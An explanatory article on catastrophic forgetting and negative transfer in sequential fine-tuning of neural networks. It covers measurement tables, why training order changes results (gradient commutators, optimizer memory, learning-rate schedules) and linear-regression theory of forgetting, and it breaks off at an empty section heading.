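# Catastrophic forgetting and negative transfer in sequential fine-tuning: why training order can make a model worse

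## What are forgetting and negative transfer, and how are they measured?

Catastrophic forgetting and negative transfer can both occur when a neural network trains on more than one dataset. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on an earlier dataset caused by training on a later one. Negative transfer occurs when training on one dataset, the source, makes the network perform worse on another, the target, than if it had trained on the target alone.

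Sequential fine-tuning can cause both forgetting and negative transfer. Developers train an already trained model further on one dataset at a time, so each stage starts from the weights of the previous stage. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) describe pipelines of several such stages as ordinary practice for language models. Training on the same datasets in another order, or shuffled together (pooled training), can produce a model with different abilities.

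### Training, datasets and tasks

A network turns an input into an output by means of its weights, of which a large language model has billions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs x together with the desired answers y, and a loss function measures how little probability the network gives to those answers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write the loss as

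L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and N for the number of input-answer pairs. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one per weight. A gradient step moves every weight slightly downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and the formula contains no term for data outside that batch.

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning does not need desired answers. The model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. In its simplest form, the step is θ ← θ + η · a · ∇ log P(y | x, θ), where a, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the model's expected reward on that input. Training is on-policy when the current model generates the answers. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used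 algorithm, also clips the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, which limits how much a drastic change in a single update can improve the training objective.

Either kind of fine-tuning can train all the weights or only a small addition to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a trained correction UV, where U and V are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of U and V is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Even though W is frozen, the correction changes the output for every input that passes through it, so forgetting can still occur.

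A dataset is a collection of examples. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) defines a task as learning a labelling function, the rule that maps inputs to correct outputs, and a domain as a probability distribution over inputs. More loosely, a domain is a body of data with a common subject, style or origin. Film reviews and restaurant reviews are two domains that can share one task, such as telling praise from complaint. Film reviews can also be used for a second task, such as guessing the genre, so two datasets can contain similar text but require different outputs.

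### Early experiments

Psychologists who used neural networks to model human memory were the first to describe catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, and then on the 17 that contain a 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the second, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also lose old associations when they learn new ones, but gradually, which is why the networks' forgetting is called "catastrophic". Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another.

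Machine learning researchers began studying negative transfer later. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces the first study to *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues, 2005), which used examples from 21 people to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. One person was the target, with 2 to 32 training examples, and others were the source. Adding data from a similar person raised accuracy on the target, but data from a dissimilar person could lower it below the accuracy reached with the target's examples alone. Both effects shrank as the number of target examples increased.

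### Four runs and a table of accuracies

To say that one dataset harmed another is to compare two runs, and the comparison is only as good as the runs behind it. A full set has four kinds:

- the untouched model, tested with no further training;
- the model after training on each dataset alone;
- the model after training on the datasets in sequence;
- the model after training on the pool.

Scores from the untouched model show whether fine-tuning damaged an ability or the model never had it. Negative transfer is defined by comparison with models trained on a single dataset, so measuring it requires those runs. A model trained on all the datasets together shows whether one network can do well on everything at once. If it also does poorly, the datasets may conflict or the network may be too small, and training order is probably not the main cause.

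Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced the usual way of recording results from sequential training. After each stage, they tested the network on every dataset, including those it had not yet been trained on, and entered the results in a table R, where R(i,j) is the accuracy on dataset j after stage i. For a pretrained model, it makes sense to add a row R(0,j) for its accuracy before fine-tuning.

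Suppose a language model trains on dataset A, questions about contract law, and dataset B, questions about tax law. All the numbers here are invented.

| Run (invented) | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 40% | 30% |
| A alone | 80% | 35% |
| B alone | 38% | 75% |
| A, then B | 55% | 68% |
| B, then A | 79% | 70% |
| A and B pooled | 78% | 74% |

Training on A alone is also the first stage of "A, then B", so the accuracy table for that sequence has three rows, one each for the untouched model, the model trained on A alone, and the model trained on A then B.

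This sequence shows both forgetting and negative transfer. Accuracy on A fell from 80% after the first stage to 55% after the second, which is 25 percentage points (pp) of forgetting. Accuracy on B reached 68%, compared with 75% when training on B alone. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this second comparison as the negative transfer gap, which is the error on the target (B) with the source (A) minus the error without it. A positive gap means negative transfer, and here the gap is 32% − 25% = 7 pp.

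In the reverse order, forgetting on B is only 5 pp and the gap on A is 1 pp. Average final accuracy is 74.5% for B then A and 61.5% for A then B. The order effect is the difference between two runs that use the same data and budget in different orders, which here is 13 pp.

### The measures and their variants

For a sequence of T datasets, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define three quantities, written here with the untouched model as the starting point where they used a randomly initialised network:

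- average accuracy = (1/T) Σ R(T,j), over all j;
- backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) Σ (R(T,j) − R(j,j)), over j from 1 to T−1;
- forward transfer = (1/(T−1)) Σ (R(j−1,j) − R(0,j)), over j from 2 to T.

Backward transfer measures how later training stages change the model's performance on a dataset it has already learned. It is −25 pp in the sequence from A to B. It can also be positive if later training improves an earlier skill.

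Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the best accuracy the model ever had on a dataset, rather than its accuracy just after training on that dataset. In their example, accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and finally 0.5 as training moves on to other tasks. The drop is 0.2 measured from the initial 0.7, but 0.3 measured from the peak, because the second stage raised accuracy before later stages lowered it. With only two datasets, the two methods give the same result unless someone also tests the model partway through a stage.

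The sign convention for backward transfer also varies. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) defines it as the earlier accuracy minus the later one, so a large positive value means heavy forgetting, whereas in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's convention it would mean improvement.

Forward transfer is more confusing because authors use the name for two different measures. The definition above takes the model's accuracy on a dataset just before training on it and subtracts the untouched model's accuracy. In the invented sequence, this gives 35% − 30% = +5 pp for tax law, because some contract law carried over to tax questions. The same run also has a negative transfer gap of 7 pp on tax law, because the model started that stage slightly ahead of the untouched model but finished it behind a model trained only on tax law. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities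 of Large Language Models* (2026) and, for reinforcement learning, *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022) instead use each task trained in isolation as the baseline for forward transfer. When the score is accuracy, that version is the negative transfer gap with its sign reversed.

Wang and colleagues require that both runs in the gap calculation use the same algorithm, since otherwise the effect of a weak training method could be mistaken for harm from the source. For sequential fine-tuning, this means the target-only run should start from the same pretrained model and use the same settings. The comparison in *Gradient Episodic Memory* is looser because its separate models, one per task, each have a twentieth as many hidden units as the shared network, so any difference in performance combines the effects of transfer and model size. Computing the gap right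 after training on the target also helps, because a gap computed at the end of a long sequence would include whatever the model forgot in the meantime.

The gap also depends on the amount of target data. Wang and colleagues point out that with no labelled target examples, the target-only model is so weak that almost any source looks useful, while with plenty of them, even a slightly different source could hurt. Rosenstein and colleagues saw harm shrink as target data grew, though only up to 32 examples. The two observations are compatible, because more target data improves the target-only model used for comparison and also makes it easier to learn which parts of the source to ignore. Which effect is larger has to be tested, and a gap measured with a thousand examples is weak evidence of what the gap would be with a hundred thousand.

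### Two faults, and what an average conceals

Forgetting affects performance on the earlier dataset, while negative transfer affects performance on the later one. Early experiments showed the two effects separately. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its first set of sums as it learned the second. Rosenstein and colleagues found negative transfer even though they fitted their model to the source and target data together, with no later stage that could cause forgetting.

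A method that reduces forgetting of A by holding the weights close to their old values may also make the model learn less of B. Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn a new task intransigence, and measure it as the pooled model's accuracy on that task minus the sequential model's. This is a stricter test than the negative transfer gap, because training on a source task can improve accuracy on the target and still leave it below the pooled model's. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) warns that a method which restrains learning of the current task can show high backward transfer and low final accuracy, since a model that never learned a task has nothing to forget. It is less settled how far retaining old tasks conflicts with learning new ones. *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (2023) argues that the apparent trade-off depends on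 how one measures forward transfer.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a loss comes from forgetting or negative transfer. The invented sequence ended with 55% on A and 68% on B, an average of 61.5%. A run that ended with 48% on A and 75% on B would have the same average, with 32 pp of forgetting and no negative transfer. A run that ended with 80% on A and 43% on B would also average 61.5%, with no forgetting and a negative transfer gap of 32 pp. These last two runs would need largely different remedies.

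Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report a case where final average accuracy does not show how much a network learned and then forgot. They trained one network on 20 tasks in sequence, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task, final average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 pp. With five passes, they were 43% and −40 pp. Adding the loss back gives the average accuracy just after each task's own stage, which was about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. The extra passes raised this accuracy by about 20 pp, but later training erased more than that gain. Someone who saw only the final averages would see a drop of 10 pp and might conclude that the network had overfitted. On shuffled data, however, the same network reached 83% with one pass and 89% with five.

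Even the accuracy on a single dataset is an average, over its questions. Harmon and colleagues therefore count individual answers: those that go from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, and those that go from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer. If ten answers in a hundred flip each way, accuracy does not move at all. Some flips are luck on multiple-choice questions, so they subtract the number that guessing would produce. With k options per question and accuracies p before and q after, the expected share of lucky right-to-wrong flips is

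((1 − p)/(k − 1)) × (1 − q).

For four options and 70% accuracy both times, that is 3% of all questions. The correction makes the simplifying assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, with independent guesses before and after training. In instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the method showed that forgetting was concentrated in questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than research on sequential learning would suggest.

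None of these scores proves that the knowledge is gone from the model's weights. A fine-tuned model may still have it but answer in the wrong format or need a different prompt. French describes an early test, the savings measure, in which the network is retrained on the old data to see how quickly its accuracy returns. Some networks that seemed to have lost everything recovered very quickly, though later work found cases where the knowledge was more thoroughly lost.

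### Comparing two orders fairly

Two training orders are comparable only if nothing else differs between the runs. Both must use the same examples, the same number of passes over them and the same batch size. Many schedules lower the learning rate steadily over the whole run, so the last dataset is trained at the lowest rates, and swapping the datasets also changes the rates used for each. Restarting the schedule at each stage removes that difference. Both runs must also use the same rule for choosing the final checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights that is tested). Choosing the checkpoint with the best score on B will favour B in either order.

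The remaining source of difference between runs is chance. A seed is the number that starts a program's random generator. It determines how the examples are shuffled, the starting values of the new LoRA matrices and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model produces. Two runs with the same training order but different seeds will therefore end at slightly different accuracies. To account for this, researchers can run every order with the same several seeds and compare the difference between orders with the variation within each order. If changing the seed alone moved the invented results by 2 pp, chance would not explain the order effect of 13 pp, but it could explain the negative transfer gap of 1 pp on A.

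## Why does the order of training change the resulting model?

Each gradient step changes a model's weights, and the next gradient depends on the new weights. If a model trains on dataset A before dataset B, the gradients for B are computed at weights that training on A has already changed. Reversing the order therefore produces different gradients from the same examples, so the model ends at different weights.

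### One step on each dataset

At the starting weights θ, the losses on A and B have gradients g_A and g_B. A step on A moves the weights to θ − ηg_A. The step on B then uses the gradient of B's loss at this new point, which differs a little from g_B.

How much it differs depends on the curvature of B's loss, meaning how fast its slopes change as the weights move. The Hessian H_B is a table of this curvature, with a row and a column for every weight. Multiplying H_B by a small movement of the weights gives the resulting change in B's gradient. Here the movement is −ηg_A, so B's gradient becomes roughly g_B − ηH_B·g_A, and the two steps together lead to

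θ_AB ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B·g_A.

The reverse order leads to

θ_BA ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A·g_B.

The first-order parts are the same, and subtracting leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B).

The expression in parentheses is the Lie bracket, or commutator, of the two updates. It is the difference between how a step on A changes B's gradient and how a step on B changes A's. The bracket is zero if the two losses depend on separate sets of weights, because neither step then affects the other loss's gradient, or if neither loss has any curvature. Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* that the error in this approximation shrinks at least as fast as η³, provided the curvature changes smoothly. For small steps, halving the learning rate therefore cuts the difference between the two orders to about a quarter.

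A difference in weights only matters if it changes performance. For a target dataset E with gradient g_E, the difference in loss is

L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η² g_E·(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B).

A negative value means that training on A and then B gives a lower loss on E than the reverse order, where E can be A, B or a third dataset. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) had already used this projection to find points in a training run where changing the order of the data would help.

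### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight x, with loss ½(x − 1)² on A and ½(x + 1)² on B. The best value for A is +1, the best for B is −1, and the summed loss is lowest at 0, where it equals 1.00. Both curvatures are 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A moves x a tenth of the way towards +1, and a step on B moves it a tenth of the way towards −1.

Starting from x = 0, the step on A moves x to 0.1. The step on B then moves x a tenth of the way from 0.1 to −1, a distance of 0.11, so x ends at −0.01. In the reverse order, x ends at +0.01. Training on A first therefore changes the result by −0.02 relative to training on B first. The formula gives the same difference. The gradients at the start are −1 and +1, so the bracket is −1 − 1 = −2, and η² times the bracket is −0.02.

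With longer blocks the gap is much larger. Twenty steps on A bring x to 0.88, and twenty steps on B then bring it to −0.77. The reverse order ends at +0.77. Each step on B removes a tenth of what remains of A's contribution to x, so after twenty steps only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, is left. In both orders the summed loss is about 1.60, and nearly all of it comes from the first dataset.

The same twenty steps on each dataset do far less damage in shorter alternating blocks, starting with A:

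| Steps in each block | Final x | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.77 | 1.60 |
| 10 | −0.48 | 1.23 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 1.00 |

Alternating between A and B in short blocks reduces forgetting because the model returns to A before training on B has erased much of what it learned from A. Pooling the two datasets reduces forgetting further because a single batch can contain examples from both.

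The two losses here have identical curvature, and order matters only because their best values differ. Rukhovich and colleagues show that the same holds for quadratic losses with many weights. With many weights, steps on B erase A's contribution only along directions in which B's loss is curved, so they may erase less of it than in this example.

Shuffled data also produces order effects, but they mostly cancel. Every pair of successive batches has its own interaction between curvature and gradient. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) argues that these interactions point in random directions under shuffling, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Under a consistent order, the sum can grow in proportion to the number of steps. LeDoux trained networks on modular arithmetic, using 0.3% of the possible inputs. Networks trained with two fixed orders reached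 99.5% test accuracy within 659 passes over the data, while random ordering gave 0.30% after 5,000 passes, and another fixed order prevented learning altogether. Modular arithmetic has a regular structure that an ordering of the examples can reflect, so this result is weak evidence about datasets of ordinary text.

### Momentum and Adam

The derivation so far assumes plain gradient steps, but most fine-tuning uses optimizers whose steps also depend on earlier gradients. Momentum keeps a running average of the gradients, m ← βm + (1 − β)g, often with β = 0.9, and moves the weights by −ηm. Adam keeps a similar average and also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradients. AdamW does the same and also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

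This memory makes order matter even where the loss has no curvature. Take one step on A and one on B with β = 0.9 and an empty average. A's gradient gets a weight of 0.10 in the first step and another 0.09 in the second, for a total of 0.19. B's gradient gets only 0.10, because training stops before the average has released the rest. Ignoring curvature, the two orders end at

θ − η(0.19 g_A + 0.10 g_B) and θ − η(0.10 g_A + 0.19 g_B).

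They differ by 0.09η(g_B − g_A). This memory term is proportional to η, whereas the bracket term is proportional to η², so the memory term is larger for small learning rates. It can also have the opposite sign to the bracket term. In the one-weight example, training on A then B now ends at about +0.009 instead of −0.01, slightly closer to the best value for the first dataset. If the blocks are long enough, x still converges to the best value for the last dataset.

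*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this for a general class of optimizers. Over a window of 16 steps with typical AdamW settings, the weight on a gradient falls from 0.815 in the first position to 0.100 in the last. The paper also measures how the difference between two orders scales with the learning rate η in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. Across four pairs of domains and three seeds, the difference scaled as η^1.988 with plain gradient steps and η^0.998 with momentum. When the optimizer's memory was lengthened as the learning rate fell, the exponent rose back to 1.960, which is good evidence that the fixed length of the memory causes the lower exponent with momentum.

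A first-order effect can still be small, and its practical importance depends on what a developer wants to compare. Sweeney used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B on two data mixtures, one half mathematics and half code, the other split 70/30. Each mixture was used for runs of 512 AdamW steps with 25 different shuffles. At the lowest of three learning rates, comparing one run of each mixture gave the wrong sign for the difference between them 16.5% of the time. At the highest, it did so 43.7% of the time, which is close to chance. At that rate, the true gap was only 0.30 times the standard deviation due to shuffling, and by Sweeney's formula a reliable comparison would need about 175 seeds for each mixture.

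Clearing the optimizer's memory between datasets is one way to remove this source of order dependence. *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) reports that such a reset neutralised the order sensitivity it detected in several image classifiers. The reset does not remove the curvature effect, though. The plain one-weight model has no optimizer memory, and training it in the two orders still produces final weights that are far apart after twenty steps on each dataset.

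### A decaying learning rate

A learning rate that falls over the whole run gives the last dataset less influence. In the one-weight model, the share of A's contribution that survives depends almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates used on B. If the twenty steps on A use a rate of 0.1 and the twenty on B use 0.01, about 82% of A's contribution survives and x ends at +0.54, still on A's side. If the rate falls linearly from 0.1 to 0.0025 over all forty steps, x ends at +0.05. This near-balance is a coincidence of these numbers, and longer blocks would again favour B.

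The order of training data also matters in pretraining, where models learn from large bodies of general text. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that models strongly overfit to the end of their training data when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak. Models whose learning rate fell linearly to zero did not, and had their lowest loss on batches from slightly before the final phase.

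*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured retention by running the finished model over its training batches in their original order. When the learning rate dropped in sudden steps, the best-retained batches could come well before the end of the run. To test whether this mattered for new data, the paper repeated the training with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time. Validation loss was lowest when that data was placed where retention was best.

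*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) is the clearest test of how data order and learning rate interact, covering more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematical text. The mathematical text either came in one pure block at the end or started earlier, mixed with web text in the same batches. Starting earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, but the pure block gave a lower loss when the rate stayed constant. The same reversal appeared in a larger model with a different architecture.

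The paper explains the reversal with a simplified quadratic model. Some weights matter only for mathematics, so web text does not train them, but random noise in the gradients still disturbs them. Mathematics steps late in training correct that disturbance. If the learning rate is constant, the rates for the mathematics steps add up to the same total wherever those steps occur, so putting them last does not reduce the training on mathematics. If the rate falls during training, putting them last lowers that total, and the loss of training can outweigh the benefit of correcting noise late. The best schedules tested kept the rate high when the mathematics data was introduced and lowered it only near the end.

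Two other results fit this account. Luo et al., in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on data sorted from low to high quality. By using a gentler learning rate decay and averaging the last few checkpoints, they improved the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random shuffling. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of curated data in the final 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed constant until that point, but a slightly lower score than the unmodified data under a smooth cosine-shaped decay. The report's untested explanation is that the cosine schedule left too little learning rate for the model to adapt.

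These are pretraining results. In sequential fine-tuning, the learning-rate schedule often restarts at every stage. The last dataset then gets a full set of large steps, and the decay within each stage does not protect what the model learned from the first dataset.

### Predicting the better order

Since the bracket depends only on gradients and curvature at the starting weights, a developer could in principle compute it and choose an order without training the model in both. Software can compute the product H_B·g_A directly, using about twice the compute of a gradient, without building the full Hessian, which would be impossibly large for a language model.

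Rukhovich and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 model learning English and Russian. They started from four checkpoints and trained for 4,000 steps with more of one language, then 4,000 with more of the other, keeping the totals equal. The bracket gave the right direction of change at three of the four checkpoints, though the predicted sizes were noisy. The model generally did better on the language that had the larger share at the end.

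Sweeney's *Geometry of Sequential Learning* tests the idea on many more combinations. Each test uses two source datasets and a target. The bracket, computed once at the start, predicts which order will give the lower loss on held-out target text. Guessing would be right half the time. With one gradient step on each source, the prediction was right in 98.1% of 480 instruction-tuning tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was right in 98.9% of 356 tests of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across four language models and various kinds of text, accuracy was between 82% and 92%. Comparing only gradient directions, without curvature, gave 61% to 78%.

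The predictor's accuracy fell as training went on. With twenty steps on each source, it was 73.1% for instruction tuning and 72.2% for preference optimisation. In 1,020 tests on Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from 93.0% at one step to 81.5% at twenty and 65.3% at fifty. When AdamW replaced plain gradient steps, the same predictor was only 57.1% accurate at twenty steps. The main language-model experiments also trained just two weight matrices in the final layer, with learning rates chosen partly to keep the approximation valid. Ordinary fine-tuning uses AdamW, often for thousands of steps, so the high figures are weak evidence of how well the method would choose an order in ordinary fine-tuning.

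The bracket can also be used to infer the order in which a model was trained. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) compares the bracket with the difference in weights between two models trained on the same sources in opposite orders, to tell which model had which order. After a single plain gradient step on each source, this gave the right answer in 92% of cases across four language models, but the trace of the order faded with further training.

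### Where the local approximation fails

The bracket formula treats gradients and curvature as fixed at their starting values. For k steps on each dataset, its leading term grows with k². In the one-weight example with twenty steps, the formula predicts that the two final values of x differ by 8, but they actually differ by 1.54. The prediction is too large because each dataset's gradient shrinks as x approaches the best value for that dataset.

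The formula gets the sign right in the one-weight example, but it may not in general. Sweeney expands the difference in target loss to third order in the learning rate η, as η²σ + η³u, where σ is the bracket's prediction and u is a correction. If the two have opposite signs, the better training order switches at a learning rate of about |σ/u|. With AdamW, the memory term also matters, so Sweeney's work on optimizer memory compares the size of the curvature correction with that of the memory term. When the correction was smaller, its predicted values had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured ones. When it was much larger, the correlation was uninformative.

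Another problem is that the bracket depends heavily on which examples are used to compute it. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured it in LoRA adapters trained on five language tasks. When they computed the bracket from the same batches they used for training, the measured difference between the two orders, as a share of the total movement, matched the formula almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.002. The learning rate at which this share reached 10% ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.05, depending on the model and the pair of tasks. Training all the weights made the models more sensitive to order than LoRA did, typically by a factor of four.

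Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko then ran a harder test, with the design and pass marks registered in advance. It used four new models and ten pairs of tasks, with separate examples for computing the bracket, training the models and measuring the loss. The predicted and actual differences in weights now pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a median cosine of 0.043, where 1 would mean the same direction. With shared examples the cosine had been 0.9987. The predicted changes in loss were much less accurate than a prediction of no change. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko don't treat this as a clean refutation, because 73 of the 120 combinations needed a learning rate outside the planned range, which made the overall result invalid under their own rules, but the usable combinations failed too.

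This result is hard to reconcile with Sweeney's accuracies of over 90%, but Sweeney's test requires only the correct sign of one number, while Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's requires the direction of a change across all the trained weights and the size of its effect on the loss. A prediction can fail their test and still pick the better order more often than chance. *Commutator Memory* offers some support for this explanation, because when Sweeney recomputed the bracket from different batches, the twenty output tokens it affected most were largely the same. Some of the bracket's effect on outputs therefore seems to carry over between samples, even if its exact direction in weight space does not. It is not yet known whether enough carries over to choose an order for a realistic run.

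In on-policy reinforcement learning, training on A also changes the answers the model produces for B, so the second stage starts with different training data as well as different weights. None of these tests covers this effect. The preference-optimisation tests used fixed pairs of answers, and a reinforcement-learning test in *Commutator Memory* used answers frozen in advance.

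## Why does training on a second dataset damage what the first one taught?

Training on dataset B changes weights that the model also uses for dataset A, and the loss on B doesn't penalize errors on A. In the one-weight model of the previous section, the damage was unavoidable because A and B needed different values of the same weight. A large model has far more weights than one dataset can determine, so some setting of the weights may well fit both datasets, but training on A and then B can still end at a setting that fits B but not A.

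### An exact answer for linear models

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) calculated the damage for models whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. Each task consists of inputs, stacked as the rows of a matrix X, and the numbers y that the model should output for them. The model starts with all weights at zero and trains on one task by gradient descent until the loss reaches zero. It then trains on the next task, starting with the weights it learned from the previous one.

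The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- No single task determines all the weights, so infinitely many settings fit it perfectly.
- One setting, w*, fits every task perfectly, and its length is at most 1.
- The data are scaled so that multiplying by X never lengthens a vector, which is only a choice of units.

The second assumption rules out noisy labels and datasets with conflicting answers for the same input. Two tasks can then differ only in their inputs, and they are "similar" when their inputs vary in similar directions.

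The weight settings that fit task A form a flat surface, which is a line if A leaves one direction free and a plane if it leaves two. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions in which A's inputs vary, so it ends at the nearest point of that surface. This is a projection. If P_A is the matrix that projects onto A's free directions, training on A has the effect

w_new − w* = P_A (w_old − w*).

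Projection never lengthens a vector, so each stage leaves the weights at least as close to w* as before. The loss on A can still rise, because a point closer to w* may lie off A's surface.

With two weights, this fits in a drawing. The solutions to A form one line, the solutions to B another, and the lines cross at w* at an angle θ. After training on A, the weights lie on A's line, at a distance of at most 1 from w*. Training on B moves them straight across to B's line, where their distance from w* is cos θ times what it was. They are now at most cos θ sin θ away from A's line, and the loss on A is at most the square of that. The loss on B is zero, so the average over the two tasks is half the loss on A. Each further stage multiplies the distance from w* by cos θ again. If the model alternates between A and B for k stages, ending on B, the average loss is at most

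½ (cos² θ)^(k−1) sin² θ.

Evron and colleagues define forgetting as this average loss over the tasks seen so far, on a scale where the loss on any task is at most 1. The formula gives these worst cases:

| Angle between tasks | 1 pass (k = 2) | 10 passes (k = 20) | 100 passes (k = 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
| 20° | 0.052 | 0.006 | almost 0 |
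| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0000005 | almost 0 |
| 80° | 0.015 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

After one pass, forgetting is worst when the two datasets are moderately similar. At a very small angle, B's line almost coincides with A's, so training on B barely moves the weights. At an angle near 90°, training on B moves the weights almost exactly along A's line, so A's answers stay right. At 45°, the weights move a long way in a direction that changes A's answers.

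When the model trains on the same tasks repeatedly, highly similar tasks cause the most forgetting. Each stage at 45° removes half of the squared error, while each stage at 10° removes only 3%, so the small initial damage at 10° lingers. The most harmful angle satisfies sin² θ = 1/k, which is 45° after one pass, about 13° after ten and about 4° after a hundred. Whether similar tasks cause more forgetting therefore depends on how often the model sees them. Doan and colleagues had earlier concluded that similar tasks carry the higher risk, which Evron and colleagues attribute to a looser bound.

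In models with more weights, there are several angles between two tasks, one for each pair of matched directions, and the bound uses whichever angle gives the largest value. One pass is guaranteed to cause no forgetting, whatever the labels, only if every angle is 0° or 90°. This condition holds, for example, when one task's inputs vary only in directions that the other task's inputs also cover.

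The worst case is the same in either order because it depends only on the angle between the two lines, but with particular data the order can still matter. Suppose the lines are 45° apart, and the starting error has length 1 and makes an angle of 20° with A's line and 65° with B's. If the inputs have the largest scale allowed, forgetting is 0.110 when the model trains on A first and 0.022 when it trains on B first. Training on A first removes little of the error, so more of it can become loss on A when the model then moves to B's line. The model ends with a loss of 0.22 on A, nearly twice the 0.12 it had before any training.

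The bound is reached when the starting error lies along A's line, so that the untrained model already answers A correctly. Training on A then changes nothing, and training on B causes all the damage. A pretrained language model is in a similar position because it already has general abilities before fine-tuning starts.

### Many tasks in a row

Forgetting can be almost total when each task appears only once. Suppose a model with two weights trains on 91 tasks in sequence. The weights that solve each task form a line, and each line is turned by 1° from the one before, so the last is at right angles to the first. Each new task shortens the error in the weights by a factor of only cos 1°. In the worst case, about 97% of the squared error remains after the last task. That error is at right angles to the first line, so the loss on the first task is about 0.97. If the model had gone straight from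 the first task to the last, that loss would have been zero.

Evron and colleagues build sequences of this kind in which most tasks also lie close to the first. As the number of tasks k grows, the average loss over all of them approaches 1, with the gap shrinking at least as fast as 1/√k. Each new task differs so little from the last that the model's loss on it is already low before training, so the loss at the start of each stage doesn't show what the model is forgetting.

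Returning to old tasks prevents this outcome. For three or more tasks in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues prove that the worst-case forgetting after k stages lies between

T²/(24ek) and the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k),

where T is the number of tasks, d the number of weights, r the largest number of directions any task determines, and e about 2.718. The result holds after more than T cycles. If each stage instead uses a task drawn at random, the expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r̄)/k, where r̄ is the average number of directions a task determines. That bound does not grow with the number of tasks. In a simulation with 128 tasks chosen to be hard for a cycle, the random order also forgot less in practice.

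These results guarantee that forgetting fades if the model keeps returning to every task, but they are less useful for estimating how fast. With ten tasks, T²/√k drops below 1 only after 10,000 complete stages, and the other two upper bounds grow with the number of undetermined directions, which is enormous in a large model. The results also assume that the model fits each task perfectly at every visit. Fine-tuning usually stops well before that, and replay returns to old tasks differently, by mixing a little old data into a later stage.

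Evron and colleagues cite two earlier studies of neural networks that found the same one-pass pattern. *Continual learning in the teacher-student setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) studied two-layer networks. A "teacher" network produced the labels for each task, and a "student" network learned them. The student forgot most when the two teachers were moderately similar. *Anatomy of catastrophic forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found little forgetting when tasks were either very similar or very distinct. Lee, Goldt and Saxe varied the labelling rule, while the linear theory varies the inputs, so the peak in forgetting at moderate similarity does not seem to depend on one definition of similarity. But neither result provides a way to place two real datasets, such as contract law and tax law, on the curve.

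### Erased or only inaccessible?

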